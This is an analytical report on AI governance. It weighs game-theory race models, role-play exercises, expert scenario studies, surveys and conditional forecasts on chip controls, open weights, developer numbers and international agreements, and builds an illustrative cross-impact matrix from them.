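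False alarms raise the necessary chance of detection further. If there were a 10 percent chance that a false alarm would set off a race between two honest countries, keeping the agreement would be worth only 5.9, and that chance would rise from 50 to 55 percent in the first example.

Governments could also make cheating less rewarding. If joint limits on chips cut a cheating country's chance of being first from 75 to 60 percent, even undetectable cheating would be worth 5.8, and mutual restraint would be stable without inspections. This supports a positive score for the influence of verified controls on a binding agreement. Unilateral controls have less of this effect because they reduce the rival's potential gain from racing but not that of the country imposing them.

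Some detection methods already seem accurate enough to meet thresholds like these, at least in simulations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could reveal hidden training. Against the most effective of eight ways of disguising the training, the method caught at least 87 percent of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, disguised training required 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model.

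But a government that wanted to cheat would choose the place where detection was least likely, so the chance of detection that matters is the lowest one available to it, not the average. If it could train at a secret site that inspectors had only a 30 percent chance of finding, cheating would be worth 6.4 in the first example, no matter how well the meters worked elsewhere. A gap of this kind appears in a separate RAND game model of compute governance from 2025, according to Ansari. It showed that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by dividing it into 58 pieces of 10^22 operations each. If the pieces ran at different cloud companies, each could stay below the size that a company had to report. Ansari adds that this is hard to detect unless the companies share information.

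### When the race has several rounds

Countries can also change course during a race. In a second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each country holds back until the other races, and then both race permanently.

Suppose that in a round without AGI, each country gets 1 if both restrain themselves and 0.5 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 1.5. With the other payoffs from the first example, neither country gains by breaking the agreement as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is at most 50 percent. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive so soon that the countries have too little future cooperation to lose. An agreement may therefore hold for years and then fail as AGI gets closer, even if the inspections and penalties stay the same.

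This version still depends on each country finding out what the other did in the last round. It also assumes that mutual restraint brings higher returns before AGI than mutual racing does, which is questionable because faster development may bring useful products sooner.

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the stable outcome. Repeated play makes the competition worse in Root's models, as do decisive new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries. Since Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help, the payoffs seem to matter more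 than the number of rounds.

More actors may also be able to join the race over time. In the model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), the cost of reproducing a new AI capability falls after someone demonstrates it, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The gap then widens between the actors who want the capability and those the authorities are willing to let have it. An agreement that only two countries had to keep at first may later depend on many others.

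### How many are racing, and who bears the risk

In the models so far, the danger falls on everyone, but if it falls only on the developer that takes the risk, racing can stop being a stable outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the stable outcomes for two companies that each develop either safely or unsafely throughout. The rules appear in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more than two companies. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end wins a prize. A company that made unsafe choices may then lose everything it has earned, but its rival loses nothing as a result.

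If r is the chance that an always-unsafe company loses everything, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Company is always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

When r is below 51.5 percent, the only stable outcome is for both companies to be unsafe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1 percent, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Governments could use this difference between private and shared risk. For example, heavy liability for accidents would make a developer bear more of the harm it caused, which could make unsafe development unattractive even when a rival was doing it. The risk needed is very high in this game, though, because the prize is so large.

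In the experiment, falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* found that leading AI models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so simulated players may be poor substitutes for human ones.

The number of developers can matter for a similar reason. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) recounts an argument based on economist Thomas Schelling's work. If racing brings a developer a fixed private gain and causes a fixed total harm that all developers share equally, each developer bears less of the harm it causes the more developers there are. Suppose the gain is 1 and the harm is 8. With five developers, each would bear 1.6 of the harm from its own racing and would hold back, but with ten, each would bear only 0.8 and would race.

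This is an argument for scoring "few" as promoting a binding agreement, but it assumes that the harm is divided among the developers. Abraham and colleagues treat the danger as a catastrophe that would harm each developer fully, however many there were. Even then, more developers would make an agreement harder to keep, because any one of them could break it. If each had a 90 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all would comply would be 59 percent with five developers and 35 percent with ten.

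### Models that include open release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines the release of AI systems that can help people find or repair software vulnerabilities. In its model, public release leads to a "Red Queen's race", in which attackers and defenders both improve and neither gets ahead. A temporary lead for defenders improves welfare, because protection depends on defenders having better tools than attackers, not on how good everyone's tools are. This supports the case for a head start like the one Anthropic gave defenders with Claude Mythos Preview. However, the capability figures came from a panel of simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, not from direct measurements of how attacks and repairs progressed.

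A head start is worth less if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this possibility, along with the share of defenders who receive protection. For example, if a developer withheld a model for six months but a rival published an equally capable one after two, defenders would have at most a two-month head start. With more developers near the frontier, a substitute would probably arrive sooner, and each developer would have less reason to withhold its weights.

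Neither argument shows that withholding is stable, because a delay may benefit society even when the developer would gain more from publishing. An agreement on release could change that incentive only if it covered most of the developers able to supply a substitute, including those in other countries.

### Intelligence Rising

Formal models usually allow each party only two or three choices. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017, lets players propose almost anything. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to pursue, and it may keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides the outcomes for all the teams at once, often using dice.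 AI advances through four levels, the last of which could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three facilitators who had run them each listed recurring events and then grouped them in a discussion led by a fourth researcher, who had not run any. They had written records for only 17 games, and described most frequencies in words:

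| Event | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Governments raced through companies that they supported | Most games |
| Governments competed directly, usually after trying to take over companies | A large minority |
| More than one team reached the most advanced AI on the last turn | Often |
| A team that was behind attacked the leader to stop it | Quite a few games |
| The parties agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together | A few games |
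| Someone broke such an agreement | Usually |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns | Never |

The last result is striking because facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice of delaying in almost every game, and many players already knew about AI risk. Teams sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced level, and those games often ended better. It may be easier to stop well before that level than just before it, as in the multi-round version of the race model.

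The timing of negotiations seemed to affect whether agreements worked. The two governments often held talks near the end of a race, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Hasty agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. Prospects were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then negotiated a treaty with strong verification. Cooperation usually also required governments to intervene in their companies, through partnerships or nationalisation.

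Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see guarantees that each side would keep its autonomy as often necessary for a good outcome, a condition the four descriptors do not cover. Their reason was that a government may attack a rival that is about to win if it expects the winner to dominate it. Similarly, in the two-country model, if the winner could credibly promise enough benefits to raise the value of coming second from 2 to 6, the gain from a head start would fall to 1, and mutual restraint would be stable without inspections. Such a promise is hard to make credible, since the winner might no longer need to keep it.

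The games are weaker evidence that verification makes agreements last, because their rules assumed that verification worked. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and told them how easy it would be to cheat based on how much effort they had put into verification. The players chose whether to cheat or comply, and at least one important team usually cheated.

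Chips and model weights also caused conflict. In about a third of the most recent games, China's actions towards Taiwan were mainly about access to chips, and Chinese forces seized the island's chip factories. Disrupting the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the countries trust each other less. This is some evidence that denying chips to a rival can hinder agreement, although a blockade or invasion is much more hostile than an export rule. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. "Withheld" weights may therefore be less secure than the label suggests, but a thief does not necessarily share them, so rivals can catch up without the public gaining access.

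The game shows much less about open release or the number of developers. Its designers chose two large companies in advance, and small companies could appear only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that it left out the rise of companies that publish their models, such as Meta and Mistral. The same three people designed, ran and interpreted the game and helped write the paper. Most players were in Europe or North America, so the finding that "China" acted more predictably than "the United States" is about how these players imagined the Chinese government.

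In some games, a domestic election ended an international understanding. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because other countries could no longer rely on American commitments. The effect depended on how players portrayed the new president, but it illustrates how an event outside the four descriptors could end a combination that would otherwise last.

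*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a discussion workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. According to AI Governance Tracker's *AI National Security Scenarios Workshop*, it was a one-day meeting in Ottawa, and the report covers five possible futures up to 2030. Such a discussion can show what officials and researchers consider important, but without opposing teams whose choices affect one another, it cannot show whether anyone would abandon a combination once it was in place.

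### Four strategies and what could undo them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 research agenda compares four strategies for advanced AI: a coordinated international halt, a US national project, light-touch regulation of private developers, and mutual threats of sabotage. The models and games suggest that each has different weaknesses.

A coordinated halt would combine a binding agreement with verified controls. The main question is whether every party would still prefer to comply as AGI came closer and more actors could build it. In the two-country model, this depends on good detection, shared fear of the consequences or a smaller reward for winning. The few agreements reached in Intelligence Rising usually did not keep every party willing to comply.

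A US national project would probably come with unilateral controls, withheld weights and few developers. It could last only if other countries let it finish. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one country racing while the other holds back is never stable, because the country holding back always does better by racing too. The model treats the two countries as equals, so it excludes the case where one has far fewer chips and might have no realistic way to join the race. That country could still steal the weights or attack the project, and players in Intelligence Rising did both.

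Light-touch regulation leaves companies to decide how fast to develop and whether to release their models, so it is compatible with many developers and released weights. But governments might not remain so uninvolved. In most games, governments began backing their own countries' companies, and towards the end they often tried to take over those companies or form partnerships with them. Real governments have many other concerns and may take longer to intervene than players in a game about AI.

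Under mutual threats of sabotage, each country would hold back because it expected the other to disrupt any attempt to get ahead. For this to work, each must be able to see the other's progress and interrupt it without starting a war. Root's single-round game suggests that mutual sabotage could be stable, though both countries would be better off cooperating. In Root's later models, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation more dangerous. In Intelligence Rising, attacks on the leader often led to wider conflict, and teams could hide their research until the last turn, when it was too late for a threat to deter them.

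## What studies built on expert judgment have found

Game models and role-played exercises show how parties might behave under rules they did not set. Other researchers have asked experts more directly which developments go together. They often use morphological analysis, in which they list every combination of states and remove any that contain a pair the experts consider incompatible.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) uses this method to build scenarios of how human technology might develop. The researchers scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and eliminated the inconsistent pairs. The AI model Claude supplied arguments, but people made the final assessments.

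Experts would have to check 37 pairs of states across the four descriptors of AI governance. Only one pair, verified controls with no agreement, would be contradictory by definition. A cross-impact balance needs twice as many scores because experts score each pair in both directions.

The methods also test different things. Morphological analysis tests whether developments can coexist, while a cross-impact balance also considers how they influence each other. Unilateral chip controls and released weights can coexist, since they did so in 2026, but that doesn't show whether either encourages the other. In morphological analysis, a single incompatible pair eliminates a combination, whereas in a cross-impact balance, a score of −2 from one descriptor may not matter if another contributes +3. A combination with no incompatible pair can still fail a cross-impact balance, because one of its descriptors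 may be under stronger pressure to move to another state.

### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

CFG's researchers started with 25 parameters for the scenarios they published in July 2025, then cut them to nine. They looked for parameters that mattered to policymakers and were as causally independent of one another as possible. Export controls appeared only as one of the things the 2024 US presidential election would affect, and the researchers set the election aside as too far "upstream".

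This filter suits a method that doesn't use influences, but a cross-impact balance measures them. CFG still describes some influences when it explains its choices. For example, it expects powerful open-weight models to limit how far one developer can get ahead, and a large lead to make government intervention easier.

To narrow down the 512 combinations of these nine yes-or-no parameters, the researchers examined pairs and triplets and excluded four groups:

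| Excluded group | Reason | Type of reason | Combinations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no reliable method of aligning advanced AI | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable | Relevance | 128 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no multilateral agreement | The first two cannot both be true without an agreement | Consistency | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Cases with misuse matter more to policymakers | Relevance | 128 |
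| A US–Chinese arms race without automated AI research | AI would probably not become a national security priority | Plausibility | 128 |

The groups overlap, so applying all four exclusions leaves 210 combinations.

CFG's reason for the alignment exclusion does not support it. If alignment matters less without automated research, an analyst could merge the "solved" and "unsolved" cases, but CFG removed the unsolved case and kept the solved one. Taken literally, this excludes the world as it was when the project ended in April 2025, because AI was not yet tripling the speed of AI research and nobody had a reliable method of alignment.

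CFG rules out the combination of a front-runner and a narrow US lead. This exclusion assumes that the front-runner would be American, and CFG also describes the lead inconsistently. It defines a narrow lead as less than one year, but its explanation of the exclusion describes a lead of at least one year. Under the second definition, the two conditions are compatible, because an American developer a year ahead of everyone would meet both.

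The exclusion concerning open weights matters most for AI governance. CFG describes it as ruling out open-weight models without large-scale misuse, but the parameter values printed beside that description rule out open-weight models with *inadequate* guardrails, where misuse is more likely. Both versions leave 210 combinations, but 70 of the 210 differ, including every surviving combination with powerful open weights. Neither version quite matches the intention, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, so it could be "yes" while people misused an open-weight model on a large scale.

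The arms-race exclusion depends on which development comes first. CFG expects automated research to turn AI into a national security priority. But its definition of an arms race requires only that both governments launch big projects to outpace each other, and they might do so to automate AI research before their rival. A test of whether two developments can coexist doesn't capture which one led to the other.

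The surviving combinations show the method's limits more clearly. Of the 210, 48 include both an arms race and a binding multilateral agreement. The definitions allow this because governments could launch their projects and sign the agreement later. Still, each development seems to work against the other. A cross-impact balance could eliminate such combinations without anyone declaring them impossible. Another 40 combine a binding agreement with powerful open-weight models, a pair that CFG never treats as incompatible.

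### From 210 combinations to five scenarios

The researchers then grouped the surviving combinations into about ten types by discussing which differences would change the story. If the availability of open-weight models did not change a story much, they merged that variation into another scenario. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published set how many surviving combinations include open weights, or how well open weights fit with the other parameters.

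CFG chose twenty experts without direct industry affiliations to comment on the drafts. In the first version of the arms-race scenario, escalating competition led to acute conflict. Some experts thought a long period of division was also plausible, so the final version has both endings. After DeepSeek's releases, the researchers added an ending in which AI development is more widely distributed. They considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

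*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the five resulting scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. In Big AI, the United States controls the supply of chips and China cannot fully overcome its export restrictions. The cost of training keeps newcomers out, while investors and fear of liability push developers to keep their best models closed. In terms of the four descriptors, this is close to a combination of unilateral controls, withheld weights and few leading developers, each of which helps sustain the others.

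In Decentralised Mayhem, one ending of The Plateau, the open release of a capable model leads governments to restrict such releases. A fictional American company, OmniAI, publishes the model's weights with safeguards intended to survive further training. Within months a research group removes the safeguards, and criminals use the altered model for a wave of cyberattacks. Only after this serious harm, and without a treaty, the United States, the European Union and China pass similar laws against publishing models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

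These stories are useful for scoring a matrix because they spell out mechanisms that an expert can accept or dispute, but they are not evidence that events would happen in this order.

### An outdated threshold for powerful models

CFG's threshold of 10^27 operations for a powerful open-weight model was a reasonable way to identify a future frontier model when CFG set it. The largest training run its researchers attributed to 2024, for xAI's Grok 3, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and they expected the largest runs to grow roughly threefold a year.

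By December 2026, the threshold no longer identified the most capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Someone could therefore publish the weights of a frontier model trained with less than a tenth of the computation that CFG requires, and CFG's parameter would still be "no". The laws in Decentralised Mayhem would not cover such a model either.

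McCandlish noted that a threshold of 10^26 operations had left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The disclosure covers most of the company's models but not necessarily the largest, and a reader replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that some may have used more than 10^26 operations.

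backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because developers outside the monitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. The problem is less severe for an agreement with a low threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations would still occupy about 16,000 H100s for six months, a thousand times the number of chips at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require inspection. But if developers keep getting more from the same computation, that margin will shrink.

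Developers are also discussing measures other than computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and it falls as models improve. Unlike a count of operations, it would reflect better training methods. But it does not cover later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it could also miss some gains in capability.

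### Fifteen million combinations from a survey

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) of the US National Intelligence University applied morphological analysis to a much larger problem. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how quickly capabilities improve and who develops them, and gave each three or four possible conditions, for a total of 15,116,544 combinations. They mention 47 conditions, but their table lists 46, the number that produces this total.

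The researchers received 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much it would affect security and stability. They invited people from AI companies, universities, defence, and research groups on AI risk, as well as members of online forums about AI alignment. Respondents rated their own expertise, and those with only basic knowledge gave much more varied answers than the rest.

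Fast progress to advanced AI received the highest impact rating, 88 out of 100, and an AI arms race came next with 86. The condition with the highest likelihood rating was that the United States or the European Union would develop advanced AI first, at 78. Two dimensions are especially relevant to international agreements and the number of developers:

| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
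|---|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Cooperation | 13 | 37 |
| | Isolation | 60 | 49 |
| | Monopolisation | 71 | 63 |
| | Arms race | 86 | 67 |
| Spread of advanced AI | Decentralised | 40 | 49 |
| | Multipolar | 56 | 66 |
| | Centralised | 75 | 38 |

Respondents thought advanced AI would be more disruptive if one group controlled it than if many people had access to it. So having few developers may make inspections easier but still be dangerous for other reasons.

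Respondents rated the likelihood of each condition independently, so the ratings are not probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. The four ratings for race dynamics, for example, add up to 216. The survey is also old. In 2022, respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving within 20 years at only 42.

A greater problem for studying combinations is how Kilian and colleagues scored pairs. They did not ask whether two conditions would support each other. They averaged the ratings that each condition had received on its own. For the likelihood of some pairs, this gives:

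| | With an arms race | With cooperation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| Multipolar | 66.5 | 51.5 | 15 |
| Centralised | 52.5 | 37.5 | 15 |

The difference is the same in every row because it is always half the gap between the ratings for an arms race (67) and cooperation (37). The pair scores could not have shown it even if every respondent had believed that cooperation was possible only among a few developers. The averages are also poor estimates of joint probability. If multipolar development had a 66 percent chance and cooperation a 37 percent chance, the chance of both could not exceed 37 percent, but their average is 51.5.

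Kilian and colleagues then built scenarios by grouping pairs with similar values, using a clustering algorithm. Two pairs could therefore end up in the same scenario because respondents had rated them as similarly likely and disruptive, even if nothing suggested that one would help bring about the other.

The survey also found correlations between dimensions, such as 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of developer. A correlation shows that two sets of ratings rose and fell together. It has no direction, and it can arise because some people give high ratings to everything. The survey is therefore useful evidence of what respondents expected and feared in 2022, but it contains no cross-impact judgments.

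### The Polycrisis Core Model

The largest relevant cross-impact balance is about global crises, with technology as one part of the system. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the world in 2040 built by a team at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. The model has 11 descriptors, including world order, armed conflict, the economy, climate and information technology. The rollout of information technology can be "limited", "managed" or "unmanaged".

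After 18 months of preparation, the team made more than 1,800 judgments. The size of each score represents the team's confidence in an influence, not its strength, so a small effect that everybody accepts could receive a 3 and a potentially overwhelming but uncertain one a 1. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a combination's stability depends on the strength of the influences within it.

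Of the 4.05 million combinations, 11 are consistent. Nine of these have a consistency value of zero, and the full results show which descriptors are tied. The nine fall into four groups whose members differ in only one descriptor. For example, each of the two largest combinations differs from its partner only in how much the climate warms. Since the other ten descriptors are the same, they give the climate states the same impact scores in both combinations, so both temperatures can be consistent only if their scores tie.

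Counting each group once leaves six distinct outcomes:

| World order | Rollout of information technology | Consistent combinations | What varies within the group | Basin (starting combinations) | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs | Unmanaged | 2 | Climate | 1,490,084 | 37% |
| Fragmentation | Unmanaged | 2 | Climate | 1,198,741 | 30% |
| Fragmentation, with general collapse | Limited | 1 | – | 539,844 | 13% |
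| Fragmentation, without general collapse | Limited | 3 | Type of conflict | 178,868 | 4% |
| Rival blocs | Managed | 2 | Type of government | 171,598 | 4% |
| Multilateral, based on rules | Managed | 1 | – | 11,118 | 0.3% |

The basins add up to 3,590,253 combinations. The remaining 11 percent presumably lead to cycles.

Unmanaged rollout occurs only with rival blocs or fragmentation, and two-thirds of all starting combinations lead to these outcomes. The only consistent combination with a multilateral order has managed rollout. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call it the "Hope attractor" because it combines democracy, low violence and economic growth. By far the fewest starting combinations lead to it, but its consistency value of 2 is the highest of the 11. The collapse, which they call "Mad Max", has a value of 1.

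In the model, however, managed rollout can be part of a hostile international order as well as a cooperative one. Two of the three consistent combinations that include it have rival blocs and international war. Governments could likewise tighten chip controls under a treaty or in preparation for a conflict.

The comparison is limited because the rollout descriptor covers information technology as a whole and does not distinguish who may buy chips or publish models. Its influences also compete with those of climate, food and energy, which the four AI governance descriptors leave out. A consistent combination in the model is therefore weak evidence of whether, for example, released weights are compatible with a binding treaty.

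Newer versions of the model reach the same main finding. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) again presents routes to the Hope attractor, and *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Cascade Institute, 2026) concludes that most of humanity's likely futures are bad but one is very good. The versions share most of their team and many of their assumptions, so they do not independently confirm the finding.

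### Conditional forecasts

Experts can also judge how one development influences another by making the same forecast under two conditions. For example, an expert might estimate the chance of a treaty if a serious AI incident occurs and if none does. The difference between the two estimates has a direction and a size, like a cross-impact judgment, but is measured in probability instead of on an arbitrary scale.

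In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, held a two-day workshop to forecast AI risks and policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers of about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts, though only five or six answered each question on average. Metaculus also publishes paired forecasts. In one pair, 11 people estimated the chance of a US–Chinese AI treaty, depending on whether the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale.

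| Condition | Outcome | Chance without the condition | Chance with it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training computation | More than ten frontier developers in 2030 | 51% | 68% | Multiplied by 2 |
| A moderate AI catastrophe | US limits on training computation by 2025 | 10% | 30% | Multiplied by 3.9 |
| Both a ban on publishing the strongest models and restrictions on how AI agents call models | AI agents improve themselves repeatedly | 90% | 60% | Divided by 6 |
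| A TikTok ban or forced sale | US–Chinese AI treaty | 5% | 1% | Divided by 5.2 |

The last column makes effects on common and rare outcomes easier to compare. For example, a fall of only four percentage points, from 5 to 1 percent, reduces the odds more than fivefold.

The participants expected limits on computation to increase the number of frontier developers, because the leaders could no longer use more computation to pull ahead. The forecast also partly reflects the workshop's definition, which counted developers as frontier developers if their training runs were within a factor of ten of the leading one. A ceiling on the largest runs lets more developers get that close. The effect could be smaller if the frontier were defined by capability, because the leaders might still have better methods.

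Aldred reports another forecast that is hard to reconcile with this one. Participants expected about four developers to be at the frontier when AI became as transformative as the industrial revolution, with an upper quartile of seven. Yet they thought there would probably be more than ten in 2030. The questions concern different dates, and different people may have answered them, but the gap is a reason not to rely on exact numbers from so few forecasters.

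Some of the workshop's unconditional forecasts can also be compared with what has happened since. The participants gave a 45 percent chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. The developers did this well before 2027, and by 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only some months. The participants gave a 15 percent chance to limits on computation by 2027, and a 16 percent chance to a US–Chinese treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030. No such treaty existed in December 2026.

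### Why a conditional forecast is not yet a cross-impact judgment

A conditional forecast can reflect a common cause as well as a direct influence. In the TikTok forecast, a forced sale might anger the Chinese government and make a treaty harder to negotiate, but it would also be a sign that relations were already bad, which alone would lower the chance of a treaty. A forecaster should allow for both effects, whereas an expert filling in a cross-impact matrix should score only the direct influence. Copying conditional forecasts into a matrix could therefore count the same indirect effect twice.

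The forecasts are also difficult to check, because only one of the two conditions can occur. Twelve people on Metaculus forecast that AI would be able to develop AI software in April 2027 if the United States did not restrict computation before 2026, and in July 2028 if it did. The United States did not, so Metaculus annulled the second forecast, and nobody can check whether restrictions would have caused a 15-month delay.

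The condition in the TikTok pair was met, and there was no treaty. That outcome fits the forecast of 1 percent, but it would have fitted a forecast of 5 percent almost as well. Testing the size of such an effect would require many similar cases, which AI governance does not have.

Researchers have continued to develop the technique, though mostly for other questions. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", which link questions about AI so that forecasters can see which answers would be most informative about a later outcome. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked experts and skilled general forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was, both overall and if certain events happened. Both groups agreed that better-than-human scores on a set of day-long research tasks would be little evidence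 of such an acceleration, because many of them already expected those scores. The experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel concluded that AI could replace human researchers, but some of the general forecasters were much more sceptical.

IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* comes closer to AI governance. Six forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build a highly advanced system, assuming that someone in the United States built it first by 2035. The overall average was 34 percent, and the forecasters averaged 28 percent, which implies about 41 percent for the experts. But the study sets only one condition and does not compare it with an alternative, so it cannot show what makes a government project more or less likely. None of these later studies considers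 chip controls, open release or the number of developers together with a binding agreement.

### Where the studies agree

All four main studies give international cooperation a small place, but their numbers mean different things:

| Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | One of five scenarios is called Diplomacy | Which stories the researchers thought worth telling |
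| Kilian and colleagues | Cooperation has a likelihood rating of 37, the lowest of four race dynamics | Average opinion in a survey |
| Homer-Dixon and colleagues | One of 11 consistent combinations has a multilateral order, with 0.3% of starting combinations in its basin | The consequences of one team's judgments |
| Aldred | A US–Chinese transparency treaty has a 16% chance by 2030 | The median of a few forecasts |

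The studies therefore agree mostly about direction. Their agreement is also less independent than it looks, because people in this field consult one another. The 20 experts who advised CFG included researchers from Epoch AI, RAND and Convergence Analysis, as well as Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who later summarised the Canadian workshop on national security. Vanessa Schweizer helped build the Polycrisis Core Model, and Weimer-Jehle cites her case for formal methods.

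The scenarios and the forecasts also suggest that governments act after something goes wrong. In Decentralised Mayhem, cyberattacks come before the ban on publishing powerful models, and the workshop's participants thought a moderate catastrophe would triple the chance of limits on computation. A standard cross-impact balance cannot represent such a temporary event, because each descriptor responds only to the current states of the others. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* adds shocks that disturb the impact scores for a time, so an analyst can check whether a combination persists despite them. An analyst could also add a descriptor for whether a serious incident has occurred.

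The studies seem to disagree about how compute controls affect the number of leading developers because they consider different kinds of control. In Big AI, control of the chip supply denies chips to rivals and helps a few American companies dominate. Aldred's forecasters considered limits on computation that apply to everyone, including the leaders, and expected them to increase the number of developers at the frontier. An expert could consistently score unilateral controls as promoting "few" and verified controls as promoting "many", provided that the verified limit was high enough for other developers to catch up.

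## A worked matrix for the four developments

The illustrative matrix below converts the evidence on the four developments into cross-impact judgments. No expert panel supplied the scores, and where the evidence conflicts, each score follows one reading of it. The calculation can show which combinations fit together only if those readings are right.

Each cell lists scores in the order given at the top of its column. For example, verified controls score −2 for no agreement, −1 for a voluntary agreement and +3 for a binding one.

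| Effect of | On controls: loose, unilateral, verified | On weights: released, withheld | On developers: few, many | On agreement: none, voluntary, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | – | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Unilateral controls | – | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Verified controls | – | −2, +2 | +2, −2 | −2, −1, +3 |
| Released weights | +1, 0, −1 | – | −2, +2 | +1, 0, −1 |
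| Withheld weights | −1, 0, +1 | – | +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Few developers | 0, 0, 0 | −2, +2 | – | −1, +1, 0 |
| Many developers | 0, 0, 0 | +1, −1 | – | +1, 0, −1 |
| No agreement | 0, +2, −2 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | – |
| Voluntary agreement | 0, +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | – |
| Binding agreement | −2, −1, +3 | −2, +2 | +1, −1 | – |

The scores in every cell sum to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends. The Cascade Institute team followed the same rule in its model of global crises, so team members who were confident that a state promoted one outcome had to be equally confident that it hindered others.

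### Reasons for the scores

The table below gives a reason for each cell with a nonzero score. A score is contested if the evidence supports the opposite sign, or no influence, about as well.

| Influence | Reason | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral controls promote released weights | Developers short of chips can let customers run the models themselves | Yes |
| Verified controls promote withheld weights | Approved chips could run a frontier model without anyone downloading it | Yes |
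| Loose controls promote many developers | More companies can buy enough chips to train near the frontier | No |
| Verified controls promote few developers | A training limit below the frontier stops newcomers from catching up | Yes |
| Loose controls promote no agreement | A country that broke an agreement could easily buy chips to get ahead | No |
| Unilateral controls promote no agreement | A country denied chips may see inspections as another way to hold it back | Yes |
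| Verified controls promote a binding agreement | Governments can check whether their rivals comply | No |
| Released weights promote loose controls | Chip limits achieve less when anyone can run a strong model | Yes |
| Withheld weights promote verified controls | Chip limits still affect who can have a strong model | Yes |
| Released weights promote many developers | Companies can build on one another's models | Yes |
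| Withheld weights promote few developers | Newcomers have to start from weaker models | Yes |
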